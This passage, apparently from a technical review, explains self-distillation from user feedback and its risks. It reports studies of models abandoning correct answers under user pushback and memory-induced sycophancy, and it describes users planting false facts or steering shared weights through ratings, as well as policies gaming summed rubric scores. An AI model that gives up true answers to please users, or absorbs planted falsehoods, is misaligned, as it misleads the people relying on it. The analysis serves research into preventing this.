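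Cursor used the same method for coding style and for how the model communicates, which makes this one of the few commercial examples of self-distillation on matters of taste. But Cursor hasn't published a separate measurement of the method's effect. Composer 2.5 was also trained on harder tasks and on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and Cursor says existing benchmarks don't capture communication style well. The model may be more pleasant to work with, as Cursor claims, but the improvement can't be attributed to the hints.

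*Productionizing self-distillation methods* (Sallade and Scharfstein, 2026), from Applied Compute, a company that customises models for businesses, describes a session in which an airline customer gives a user ID and asks to cancel all upcoming flights. Qwen3-4B looks up a reservation without having a reservation number. The developers insert a description of the tools just before the mistake and compare the model's probabilities with and without it. Most of the differences are noise or style. In one sentence, for instance, the self-teacher gives "I" a higher probability than "My".

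Applied Compute's remedy is a relevance mask. A judge marks the positions where the difference has to do with the hint, and the loss counts only those:

L = Σ_t m_t · KL( student at t ‖ self-teacher at t )

Here m_t is 1 at a marked position and 0 elsewhere. In the airline example, the mask keeps the positions where the self-teacher would look up the user instead of the reservation, or ask instead of calling the tool. In the note to Mrs Hale, it could keep the new opening and drop "Please know that". The judge, rather than the self-teacher, would then have to guess what the manager meant by "cold", but a developer can read the judge's choices and overrule them.

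Sallade and Scharfstein also recommend an easy test before any training, in which the model does the task with and without the hint. If the hint doesn't improve the answer, there is nothing useful to distil. Even on a quick reading, the manager would notice the "dear friend" in the note to Mrs Hale.

They also found that rephrasing a hint made no meaningful difference, but changing its content did. "Do better" was less useful than a reminder that the model had two attempts left and should run the checker first. Hints attached to one turn worked much better than a broad comment on a whole session, even if the broad comment gave the correct answer. The divergence between student and self-teacher was largest immediately after the hint and faded with distance, so a complaint at the top of a long document may have little effect on its last page.

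Applied Compute also warns that a run can appear to succeed while the model learns the wrong thing. In some runs the target behaviour improved within ten steps, but the gains did not generalise because the model had memorised a narrow dataset or picked up an unrelated habit of the self-teacher. The loss still falls in both cases, since it measures only how closely the student matches the self-teacher, and even learning to write "I" instead of "My" lowers it. Applied Compute sells software for inspecting such runs and gives few figures, so these are a practitioner's impressions rather than controlled results. They are consistent with Pan and colleagues' measurements of how much of the signal goes to style.

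### Feedback that follows the answer step by step

The best controlled evidence on which parts of an answer a comment changes comes from Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems and changed only the source of the training signal. The first version used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. In the second, the self-teacher saw a reference solution. In the third, it saw a critique from a much larger model, which copied the student's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there.

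| Training signal | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer | Problems solved at least once in 12 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward (GRPO) | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

Training with the critique gave an average accuracy 16.11 points higher than GRPO and 5.27 points higher than training with the reference solution. The maps of advantages suggest why. A reference solution may use a different method or notation from the student's, so the self-teacher given one disagreed with the student almost everywhere, even when the student's whole answer was correct. Given the critique, the self-teacher supported the correct steps and disagreed sharply just after the wrong one.

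The experiment was small, with 282 training problems and 30 test problems. Each test problem was answered 12 times, so a lead of 5.27 points is a difference of 19 answers out of 360. Kara and Ersoy also used the same 30 problems to choose the best checkpoint for each figure, which inflates every method's score. The lead over GRPO is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the lead over reference solutions needs to be replicated. The experiment also relied on a strong critic, which had to be good enough to solve the problems and was given the reference solutions.

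The results depended heavily on how the critic quoted the student. When it wrote only "This step is correct", without repeating the step, the self-teacher drifted towards other wordings and marked down correct work. When it quoted the wrong step and then corrected it, the advantages were mostly positive, even at the mistake. Kara and Ersoy attribute this to language models' tendency to continue a passage as it continued earlier in the prompt. Quoting a step therefore protects it from being marked down, whether or not it is correct.

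If this is right, a user who comments that "I am writing to express my condolences" sounds stiff may make that phrase more likely, because the comment puts it into the self-teacher's prompt. Two methods avoid this. Zhao and colleagues have the model quote the first faulty sentence, but the software uses the quotation only to find the place and leaves it out of the self-teacher's prompt. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the critique quotes each faulty sentence and gives a fix, then the student rewrites its answer from the last error onward. Training uses the rewritten version, so it doesn't reinforce the old sentence.

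### Does a letter have steps?

A critic could revise a condolence letter by copying the good sentences and rewriting the cold ones, but coldness is harder to locate than a mathematical error. A critic of a mathematical answer can compare it with a correct solution and find the first error, after which the reasoning can't be trusted. A letter can be cold because of the order of its sentences, or because three acceptable sentences in a row don't mention the dead man. A critic who rewrites one sentence has decided where the coldness was, and another reader might have chosen a different sentence.

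Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, provide some evidence from answers without steps, using health questions that have many acceptable answers. They gave the self-teacher either a model answer or the criteria physicians would use to grade the reply. Across the student's own answers, the criteria changed the probabilities 1.7 times as much as the model answer did, with an average KL divergence of 0.373 per token against 0.212. The model answer had a large effect on the probability of its own words but little on the student's. The ratio hardly changed when they excluded the first and last tenth of each answer, because greetings and sign-offs mostly reflect style.

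Feedback can therefore strongly affect an answer without following it sentence by sentence. But a bigger shift may not be in the right place, and the experiment didn't compare general criteria with comments tied to particular sentences. Shen and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They found that critiques of particular answers taught writing styles better than a description of the style alone, though the critiques didn't mark which words to keep. A direct test would be an experiment like Kara and Ersoy's on letters or essays, with people as judges.

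### Training the self-teacher to read feedback

SDPO relies on whatever skill the model already has at interpreting a comment. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, train that skill. The student writes several answers, each answer gets its own feedback f, and a test decides which answers are correct. The software then scores each answer:

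s(y) = β · log [ π(y | x, f) / π(y | x) ]

An answer's score, s, is SDPO's advantage summed over the answer and multiplied by a constant. A self-teacher that uses feedback well should give correct answers high scores and wrong answers low ones. Training the self-teacher minimises −log sigmoid(s − δ) for a correct answer and −log sigmoid(δ − s) for a wrong one, where δ is the midpoint between the average scores of the two groups. The student's probabilities stay fixed while the self-teacher trains. Ordinary self-distillation then updates the student five times for every self-teacher update.

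Even without the extra training, it is worth checking whether the self-teacher's scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) describes one system in which the self-teacher marked down the student's tokens in both kinds of answer, and its scores separated the two little better than chance. In another system, where the scores did separate them, self-distillation raised accuracy by about 27 points. Li and colleagues found that the gap between correct and incorrect answers shrank during training with plain SDPO but widened with their method.

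On the programming-contest problems that Hübotter and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B reached 49.6% with this method, compared with 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO. On science questions, with the model writing its own critiques of failed attempts, it averaged 78.1%, compared with 74.9% for SDPO. The extra step lengthened training by 30–55%. The method scored lower than GRPO on hard mathematics and with base models, which are poor at interpreting feedback.

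The method needs a test that separates correct answers from wrong ones, and there isn't one for the note to Mrs Hale. A developer could instead use a thumbs-up, or whether the user kept the text, as the score, but the self-teacher would then learn to interpret comments in whatever way earns approval. Because the score also covers the whole answer, it can teach the self-teacher to prefer good letters to bad ones without teaching it which sentence was cold.

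### Adding a reward

Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, start from the objection that the self-teacher is only the same model with a better prompt, so the student shouldn't copy it uniformly. They add a reward to the objective and penalise divergence from the self-teacher instead of from the starting model. The best policy then has a familiar form:

new probability ∝ self-teacher's probability × e^(reward / β)

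Suppose the self-teacher writes two kinds of warm note equally often, one accurate and one with the invented friendship. If the accurate note is worth 1 more to the manager and β is 0.5, the odds in its favor become e², or 7.4 to 1, and the student would write it 88% of the time. Plain self-distillation would leave the two equally common.

The theory needs a reward that nobody has measured. In practice, Yu and colleagues have the self-teacher and the student each write an answer, then assume that the self-teacher's is better. A loss like DPO's raises the probability of the self-teacher's answer relative to the student's. In the example, a note claiming a dear friendship would be treated as the better answer whenever the self-teacher wrote it. The method therefore depends on the assumption that the comment improved the whole answer.

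The assumption is reasonable when the self-teacher has a worked solution or an expert demonstration, as it did in these experiments. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.2% on three mathematics competitions, against 64.2% for ordinary self-distillation and 63.8% for GRPO. It made the right tool call in 72.0% of cases, against 65.6% for self-distillation and 68.8% for GRPO, though the test had only 94 questions, so the lead over GRPO is about three questions. Training was also more stable, with no late decline. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or noisy hint makes a weak self-teacher, and that open-ended tasks still need study. For a letter, one could drop the assumption and ask the manager which version is better. That would supply a real reward, but the manager, who has already commented once, would have to make a second judgement.

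### Reasoning about the comment first

In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model reviews its failed attempt, much as a person told "this feels cold" would probably reread the letter before changing it. The model writes a short diagnosis of what caused the failure and what would have avoided it, and adds any general lesson to a "playbook", a running list of notes. The self-teacher then scores the old answer using the diagnosis, the playbook and the raw feedback.

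One task is to write programs, in an unfamiliar language, that accept or reject strings of coloured symbols. In one case, the feedback was that the program had wrongly rejected a string. The diagnosis pointed to the line responsible, which rejected any string that started with a symbol outside the target pattern. The next attempt overcorrected and could loop forever. After a second diagnosis identified this problem, the following program passed every test.

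On this task, Qwen3-4B solved 35.8% of the test problems after training, compared with 1.0% for SDPO. Without the diagnoses, the share of individual test cases passed fell from 77.0% to 51.4%. On another task, labelling terms in financial reports, removing the diagnoses lowered the score by only about one point. Diagnosis seems to matter most when the model rarely succeeds and the cause of its failures isn't clear from the raw feedback. Training sometimes became unstable later, and the researchers suggest switching to GRPO once the model succeeds more often.

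Zhao and colleagues separate the diagnosis from the placement. Their model compares a wrong answer with a correct one, writes down the idea that would repair it, and quotes the first wrong sentence. The self-teacher gets the idea, and the loss counts only tokens from that sentence onward. These are average accuracies over four sciences and tool use:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
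| SDPO | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| Placement only | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| Diagnosis only | 69.7% | 72.3% |
| Both | 72.8% | 73.5% |

Restricting the loss to the right part of the answer had almost no effect by itself on the smaller model and made the larger one worse. It helped once the self-teacher also had a diagnosis. Restricting the loss to part of the note to Mrs Hale might fail to help for the same reason, if the self-teacher has only the complaint that something feels cold.

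These results support a suggestion by one of SDPO's developers, made in an interview, that the self-teacher should reason about an unclear comment first. *ReTeach* (2026) extends this with several rounds of reflection and new attempts. However, all of these experiments had tests or known answers. Zhao and colleagues also relied on a correct answer for their diagnoses, and they warn that diagnosis may be less reliable for ambiguous problems. A model might decide that the note is cold because it uses the widow's surname, and the self-teacher would then push for a change to "Mrs Hale" more confidently than before. An advantage of the diagnosis over a table of probabilities is that the manager could read it and say whether it is right.

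### Why one remark barely moves the weights

The manager's comment can change the next draft immediately while it is in the conversation, because the model computes every new token from text that includes the comment. Self-distillation trains the model in small steps to make the same change without the comment.

Suppose the stiff opening has a probability of 0.8, and the comment lowers it to 0.2. The odds go from 4 to 1 in favour to 4 to 1 against, so their natural logarithm falls by 2.77. If each training update lowered the logarithm by 0.05, the change would take about 55 updates. In practice, Kara and Ersoy used 32 answers per update and a learning rate of 0.000005, which is roughly the most that an update changes a typical weight. Average accuracy peaked after 50 updates, or about 1,600 critiques. The simulated user who wanted concise and casual summaries needed only about 50 comments,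 but nearly all of them asked for the same thing.

A developer could take larger steps, but the update from one letter is reliable only for small changes. Because the same weights produce every other answer, a large update would disturb text that has nothing to do with condolences. It would also amplify the comment's other effects, so the model would become more likely to claim dear friendships as well as to say it was sorry. Averaging over many comments would not remove the changes that every complaint produces, such as padding.

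Repeating one comment many times can make the model memorise the example, as Sallade and Scharfstein saw with narrow datasets. The old draft also goes out of date once the student stops writing the stiff opening. Zhang and colleagues made at most four rounds of updates on each batch of problems.

For now, as Sallade and Scharfstein observe, user feedback usually changes the context and not the model. A product can store the note "prefers warmer letters" and add it to later prompts. The note takes effect immediately and is easy to delete. Zhang and colleagues' playbook does both during training. A lesson from one failure is available to the self-teacher as text at the next update, and it changes the student's weights gradually as it proves useful on other problems.

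## What happens when the comment is mistaken, or right for only one person?

Suppose a user asks whether 17 is prime, the model answers "17 is prime", and the user replies, "No, it isn't." Self-distillation adds that reply to the self-teacher's prompt like any other comment, without checking who is right. What the student learns then depends on how the self-teacher responds to the reply.

### When the self-teacher gives in

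Say that the student gives "prime" a probability of 0.95 after the words "17 is". With the objection in its prompt, the self-teacher might do any of the following (the numbers are invented):

| Self-teacher's reaction | Its probability for "prime" | Advantage | Effect on the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in | 0.40 | −0.86 | Weakens it |
| Wavers | 0.60 | −0.46 | Weakens it |
| Holds firm | 0.95 | 0 | None |
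| Becomes surer | 0.98 | +0.03 | Strengthens it slightly |

In the second row, the self-teacher would still usually write that 17 is prime, but training weakens the answer anyway.

One mistaken objection barely changes the model's weights. A misconception that many people share, such as the belief that muscle turns into fat, is more dangerous because their objections all push the weights in the same direction.

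A developer who has a way to verify answers can avoid training on mistaken objections to correct ones. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) describes a method that distils feedback only into answers that a verifier has marked wrong, partly because self-distillation on correct answers can make training collapse. If a user objected to "17 is prime", the verifier would mark the answer correct and the method would not use the objection.

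### When do models give in?

Language models often abandon a right answer when a user merely doubts it, but the same doubt can lead them to correct a wrong one. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test:

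| Room to reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 13.8% |
| Up to 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| Up to 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% |

The challenge lowered accuracy by 1.3 points with the short reply, a drop that could be chance. It raised accuracy by 5.7 points with the long reply, because the model had room to work through the question again.

SDPO's self-teacher generates no text, so the first row is the closest match. On that evidence, most objections would fail to sway it, whether mistaken or justified. But the first row may understate the effect of mistaken objections, because Lee counted only changes of answer, whereas training responds to any drop in probability. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tell the self-teacher to use the user's message as a guide, which is a stronger push than "Are you sure?"

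Letting the self-teacher reason about a comment first, as SDPO's developers have suggested, would move it towards the last row, where the model corrected three times as many wrong answers but also abandoned twice as many right ones. Lee gives a rule for when such a trade is worthwhile:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Here a is the share of disputed answers that were initially right, c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Accuracy rises when a is below c / (c + k), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies. Lee disputed every answer, so a was the model's initial accuracy. Real users presumably object more often when the model is wrong. If 30 of every 100 disputed answers were initially right, and c and k stayed the same, about 56 would be right after the challenge.

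So learning from objections could help on balance even if some are mistaken. However, Lee measured the model's next answer in the same conversation, and the balance might differ once training has changed the weights. A good average would also hide shared misconceptions, where most objections are wrong.

Models sometimes accept a user's mistaken suggestion even when they were certain of their answer, though on average they do so more often when they were unsure. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with questions in medicine, economics and business. They asked each question 50 or 100 times and called the model certain if it always chose the same option. Then they suggested a new option, which was always wrong. Averaged over the models, the switching rate was 10% to 29% when the model was certain and 30% to 40% when it was not, depending on the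 subject. The gap varied widely. On economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when certain and 77% when uncertain, while on medical diagnosis the rates for GPT-5.4 were 17% and 18%. Models also switched more often when the suggestion was plausible or the user seemed to be an expert.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that confidence protected answers less. When an objection named an alternative, most of the post-trained models they tested gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. The two teams tested different models and measured confidence differently, which may explain why their results differ. Both found that models abandon high-confidence answers, so a developer can't rely on a model's confidence to stop a mistaken comment from changing its answer.

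If uncertainty does matter, mistaken comments could also reinforce one another. The student and the self-teacher share weights, so an update that makes the student less confident that 17 is prime does the same to the self-teacher, and the next objection may then shift the self-teacher's answer more easily. Freezing the self-teacher at its original weights would prevent this, though each mistaken comment would still affect the student.

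### Does this training make models more sycophantic?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of sycophancy before and after self-distillation on users' replies. This gap is serious because the method trains a model to answer as if it already knew what the user would say.

The nearest result comes from Kleine Buening and colleagues, who tested Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, before and after training on chat logs. The score went from 36.6% to 36.5%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. This is mildly reassuring about the model's knowledge, but TruthfulQA has no users who object to an answer. One of the simulated users in their paper had the profile "Less Filler Praise & Sycophancy", but that user objected to openings such as "Good question", not to agreement with false claims.

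Hwang and colleagues warn that a personalised model could treat a user's past reactions as a reason to agree with the user's beliefs, and that repeated interactions could then reinforce those beliefs. They don't report testing whether their own training has this effect, but they advise developers not to take agreement or praise as evidence that a claim is correct.

Yao and colleagues studied ordinary post-training by comparing 13 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models at different stages of training. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines an earlier finding that sycophancy rose significantly during Olmo 3's DPO training, with no apparent cause in the data. Removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the sycophancy only slightly.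 Reading users' comments before training on them therefore doesn't replace testing the model afterwards.

The test also has to include users who are right, because a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on a test that counted only abandoned right answers. Lee found that adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal activity eliminated the abandoned right answers but also cut the share of corrected wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%.

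### A correction, a taste or a new request

The user who said that 17 isn't prime might have been working in base 9, where "17" means sixteen. In that case the objection is correct, but only for that user, and the model shouldn't change its answer for anyone else. Models can also be too slow to accept an unusual convention. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to write feedback on mathematics answers that were supposed to use base 9. The model struggled to accept the convention, and its reasoning became so long that the researchers dropped that part of the experiment.

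One reply can also combine comments with different scopes. Suppose the manager had given the date of Tom's memorial as Thursday, but the note to Mrs Hale said Friday. The manager replies, "It's Thursday. Make it warmer, and write one to his brother too." The first comment corrects an error that any reader would want fixed, the second expresses the manager's taste, and the third is a new request. Plain SDPO puts the whole reply into the self-teacher's prompt and trains on the result.

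Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, separate these parts before training. Their test is whether someone could leave a remark out of account and still give a fully valid answer to the original request. If V is the set of fully valid answers, a remark falls into one of three categories:

| Category | Definition | In the example | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
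| Fix | Every answer in V satisfies it | The right date | The model's default behaviour |
| Spec | Some answers in V satisfy it and others don't | A warmer tone | A second component that suggests revisions |
| Null | It conflicts with the request, is unclear, or asks for something else | A letter to the brother | Nothing |

The method, called SLIFT, works as follows:

1. The original model splits the user's reply into single remarks.
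2. It assigns each remark to a category. At this step its prompt contains only the request and the remark, with a reminder that a user's having said something later doesn't show that the request required it.
3. Self-distillation trains a "Generalist", with only the Fix remarks in the self-teacher's prompt. A second penalty keeps the Generalist close to how the original model behaves without feedback.
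4. A "Specialist" learns to read a request and the Generalist's draft, then either approve the draft or suggest a small change. The Spec remarks determine what it should suggest during training, but they aren't in its prompt.
5. In use, the Generalist revises its draft once if the Specialist suggests a change.

Both components are adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an unchanged model. When Li and colleagues applied the method to feedback from real users, Qwen3-8B classified only 19% of remarks as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. This standard is stricter than Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter, which kept nearly half of complaints as useful to other people.

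### Does sorting the feedback help?

Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 pieces of real feedback from WildChat. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where the last column shows how often a reward model preferred the new answer to the logged one:

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Preferred to logged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 77.4 |
| SDPO on the whole reply | 79.8 | 41.8 | 75.7 |
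| Generalist, Fix remarks only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 77.5 |
| Generalist, Fix and Spec remarks | 82.9 | 44.6 | 77.8 |
| Generalist and Specialist | 86.4 | 47.7 | 78.8 |

SDPO left the model worse than it started on all three measures and on MMLU-Pro. The same happened with a second model, Ministral3-14B. But in Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, SDPO had raised Qwen3-8B's scores on IFEval and AlpacaEval, even with unfiltered conversations. Li and colleagues used a different sample of WildChat, trained an adapter, and matched the self-teacher's full probabilities at each position, not just the probability of the token in the answer. Any of these differences could have contributed to the conflicting results. Li and colleagues were also testing their own method, so they had less reason to tune SDPO. Even so, the small gains from chat logs look less dependable than they did in the original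 paper.

The Generalist also differed from SDPO in having a frozen self-teacher and an extra penalty, so comparing the two doesn't show that sorting alone caused the gains. The fourth row tests sorting more directly, because it adds the Spec remarks back and keeps the rest of the Generalist's training the same. With Qwen3-8B, this cancelled nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval and most of the gain on IFEval. With Ministral3-14B, it raised both scores slightly. The evidence that tastes do harm when learned as default behaviour therefore comes mainly from Qwen3-8B.

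The training examples in which the Specialist approves a draft and leaves it unchanged mattered more. When Li and colleagues removed them, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell from 86.4 to 72.2, probably because unnecessary revisions violated instructions that the draft had followed.

Feedback from real people is harder to sort. An independent language model agreed with 84% of the Fix labels on real feedback, compared with 92% on feedback from a simulated user. It also judged real feedback to be clear, specific and usable in 50% of tasks, compared with 97% for simulated feedback. This is another reason to expect personalisation to work less well for real users than the experiments suggest.

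Li and colleagues report no test with false corrections. If a user says that 17 isn't prime, the remark should be labelled Null, because no valid answer satisfies it. The sorting step may be more likely to detect this than a self-teacher prompted to follow the remark. But the same model does the sorting, and if it is prone to the same misconception, it could label the remark a Fix and train the error into its default behaviour.

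The method also doesn't learn what any particular person likes. The Specialist is instructed not to assume a preference it can't observe in the request or the draft. In one test, a user wanted an email asking a manager for feedback on a dashboard, and the Specialist suggested a shorter opening and bullet points for a busy reader. This is a sensible guess about emails to managers, but a user who dislikes bullet points would get them anyway.

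### Where to keep a personal preference

A developer who wants to remember one person's taste can keep it in four places:

| Place | Main cost | Main risk | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Training, but nothing extra per answer | Everyone gets one person's taste | Train again or restore an earlier version |
| An adapter for each user | Training, storing and loading many adapters | Too little feedback, with nobody else's to balance it | Delete the adapter |
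| Memory, searched at each request | Searching, and a longer prompt | The wrong note, or the right one in the wrong setting | Edit or delete the note |
| A standing prompt | A longer prompt every time | The user has to put the taste into words | Edit the prompt |

Updating shared weights works well for corrections that apply to everyone. If one user hates emojis and another loves them, their comments push the same weights in opposite directions, and the model ends up following whoever comments more often. When Kleine Buening and colleagues tested a reversed preference, the model soon unlearned its old style, which is useful when one person changes their mind but not when two people with opposite preferences take turns giving feedback.

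Training a separate adapter for each user avoids this conflict, but most people seldom comment on an answer, so each adapter would have little data to learn from. Storage is a smaller problem. An adapter the size of Li and colleagues' Specialist would add about 44 million weights to Qwen3-8B, or roughly 87 megabytes at two bytes each, so a million users would need about 87 terabytes. Because each adapter learns from only one person's replies, no other user's feedback will counteract a mistake such as that person's belief that 17 isn't prime. Adapters are also hard to edit, so a user who wants to keep the short answers but lose the jokes can't remove only the jokes.

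Notes in text are easier to inspect, and one model can use notes that another wrote. When Hwang and colleagues gave untrained models the notes that their trained models had written, accuracy at predicting users' choice of flight rose from about 41% to between 49% and 55%, still lower than with training.

Memory also creates its own form of sycophancy, which *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls "memory-induced sycophancy". *PersistBench* (2026) reports that removing stored memories from the prompt substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, though a failure rate of about 30% remained. Some of the remaining failures may be artefacts, because the judge could still read the memories and may have counted chance agreement with them as sycophancy.

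*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that counts only agreement with claims that need correction or qualification. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised such agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with someone of a different character also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. Part of the increase therefore came from the presence of personal material, whether or not it described the right person.

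Personal information doesn't always have this effect. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personal information led the nine models it tested to challenge users' assumptions more when their role was to give advice, but to abandon their own positions more often when they acted as a social peer. A companion chatbot that remembers its user may therefore need closer monitoring than a tax-advice chatbot that does.

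Developers can reduce the risk by choosing what to store. A note that someone prefers short answers is unlikely to make a model agree with a falsehood, but a note that they distrust vaccines might. Even an accurate, harmless note can cause trouble if the model uses it too often or in the wrong context, which *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) calls over-personalisation. For example, the manager who likes warm letters may not want one when dismissing an employee.

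Even so, a note is enough for most tastes that a user can state, which leaves training for those that notes fail to capture.

### Deliberate steering

Some users will write replies intended to change the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and that users might steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour over time. If each user has a separate adapter, most of the damage stays with the person who caused it, but if the weights are shared, a few people could change everyone's answers.

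Simple ratings have the same weakness. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) cite a 2025 demonstration that one user with no special access could plant lasting false facts through prompts and ratings. To compare possible defences, they trained small models on a stream of true and false claims. Without a check on truth, models that learned the most surprising claims later asserted 84% to 93% of the lies. These rates may not apply to self-distillation, because the experiments used ordinary fine-tuning.

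Testing the model on unrelated facts after each update didn't filter out the lies, because a lie barely affects facts other than the one it concerns. A developer who watches only general benchmarks would miss the lies for the same reason. Comparing each claim with what the original model believed worked better. It separated lies about familiar facts from new information fairly well, but it was little better than guessing at separating those lies from legitimate updates, such as a change in who holds an office, because it detected only whether a claim contradicted the model's earlier beliefs. A self-teacher that always kept its original beliefs would have the same fault, since it would reject a user who is right about something new.

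Checking disputed claims against trusted sources recovered the legitimate updates and let in no lies, as long as attackers couldn't plant sources. When attackers planted sources supporting 30% of the lies, the system did worse than one that relied on a judge alone.

Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest putting principles into the self-teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets feedback. They haven't tested this, but it could help when the comment alone is enough to reveal the problem. If a user complains that the model refused a dangerous request, for example, a principle that the model should refuse such requests might keep the self-teacher's probabilities close to the student's, so the student would learn little or nothing from the complaint. Another principle might be to follow requests about tone without changing any facts.

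Putting a principle in the prompt might not make a model apply it. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, it abandoned 7.3% of right answers, compared with 7.9% without the instruction, which is no measurable improvement. This was a small model with little room to reply, and a larger one may do better.

If only the self-teacher's prompt contains the principles, the student could also learn to imitate whatever they change in the teacher's answers, even when the user's comment is harmless. For example, a principle about caution could make every answer more hedged. Putting the same principles in the student's prompt during training would largely prevent this, because the comment would then be the main difference between the two prompts.

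No set of principles can give a self-teacher information it lacks. If a user claims that a regulation changed last week and the self-teacher has no information about the change, it can't distinguish a correction from a lie. Principles also can't reveal a campaign spread over many accounts. A hundred people might each politely ask for more mention of one company's products, and every request would look like an ordinary preference. The self-teacher's prompt contains only one conversation at a time, so the developer would have to look for the pattern across the logs or limit how much any group of accounts can contribute to an update.

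## Can written criteria replace the missing test?

People can usually name a few things a good apology should contain. If a developer writes these down as a rubric, a language model can check them one at a time. This replaces one vague opinion with several smaller questions, some of which have fairly definite answers. Developers first used rubrics to score answers for reinforcement learning, and in 2026 three teams showed them to the self-teacher instead. Both uses have improved models, but mostly in medicine and science, where the criteria are closer to facts than to matters of taste.

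### From a checklist to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn criteria into a reward as follows:

1. A language model reads a question and a good reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question.
2. It labels each criterion, and each label has a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a particular mistake.
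3. The policy writes 16 answers. An LLM judge gives each answer a 1 for every criterion it meets and a 0 for every one it misses.
4. The software adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight.
5. GRPO trains the policy on the resulting scores.

With w for a criterion's weight and c for the judge's mark, the fourth step is

score = Σ w · c / Σ w

One of their rubrics is for a question about a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. An answer must use the right formula for the dose of bicarbonate and recommend about 150 units over the first four hours. It should also explain why the doctor gives only part of the calculated 780 units at first. Someone with the reference answer could mark all of this with little room for opinion. A unit test is the simplest rubric, with a single criterion that a program can mark. Rubrics can also add to a test. The survey *From Holistic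 Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematical answers that a right-or-wrong check would accept.

In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark out of ten. This did best overall, although it makes the score harder to explain. Gunjal and colleagues used this version to compare criteria from different sources. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on health questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 34.8% after training with the physicians' criteria, 35.9% with criteria that a language model wrote from a reference answer, and 32.0% with criteria that a language model wrote without one. With no rubric, it scored 23.9%. So a language model could write the criteria in place of physicians if it had a good reference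 answer. For a subjective task such as writing a letter of apology, someone would first have to choose a good letter to use as the reference.

### Two letters that both score 0.6

Suppose someone has lost a friend's camera and asks for a letter of apology. Letter A reads, "I left your camera on the train on Tuesday. I have ordered the same model, and it will reach you on Friday." Letter B reads, "I feel terrible. I know how much that camera meant to you, and you have every right to be angry." A judge marks them against an invented rubric:

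| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what the writer did | 2 | Yes | No |
| Offers to put it right | 2 | Yes | No |
| Acknowledges the friend's feelings | 3 | No | Yes |
| Sounds warm | 1 | No | Yes |
| Makes no excuses | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 6/10 | 6/10 |

Letter A is frank but cold, and Letter B is warm but vague. The judge marked what each letter lacked, but the summed score is 0.6 for both. If the other two letters in the group each score 0.2, GRPO gives A and B an advantage of +1, and training reinforces their coldness and vagueness as strongly as their frankness and warmth.

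Adding up marks also lets a policy miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns. A third letter might be warm, admit the loss and promise a new camera, then add that the friend should have mentioned the broken strap. It loses 2 points for making an excuse but still scores 0.8, more than either of the others. One alternative is to group criteria and give credit only if the answer meets every criterion in the group.

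### Showing the rubric to the self-teacher

Self-distillation doesn't need the sum, because the whole rubric can go into the self-teacher's prompt. After Letter A's first sentence, the self-teacher might favour a sentence about the friend's feelings. In Letter B, it might favour one about what happened to the camera. The two letters then get different corrections without a judge or a group of answers to compare.

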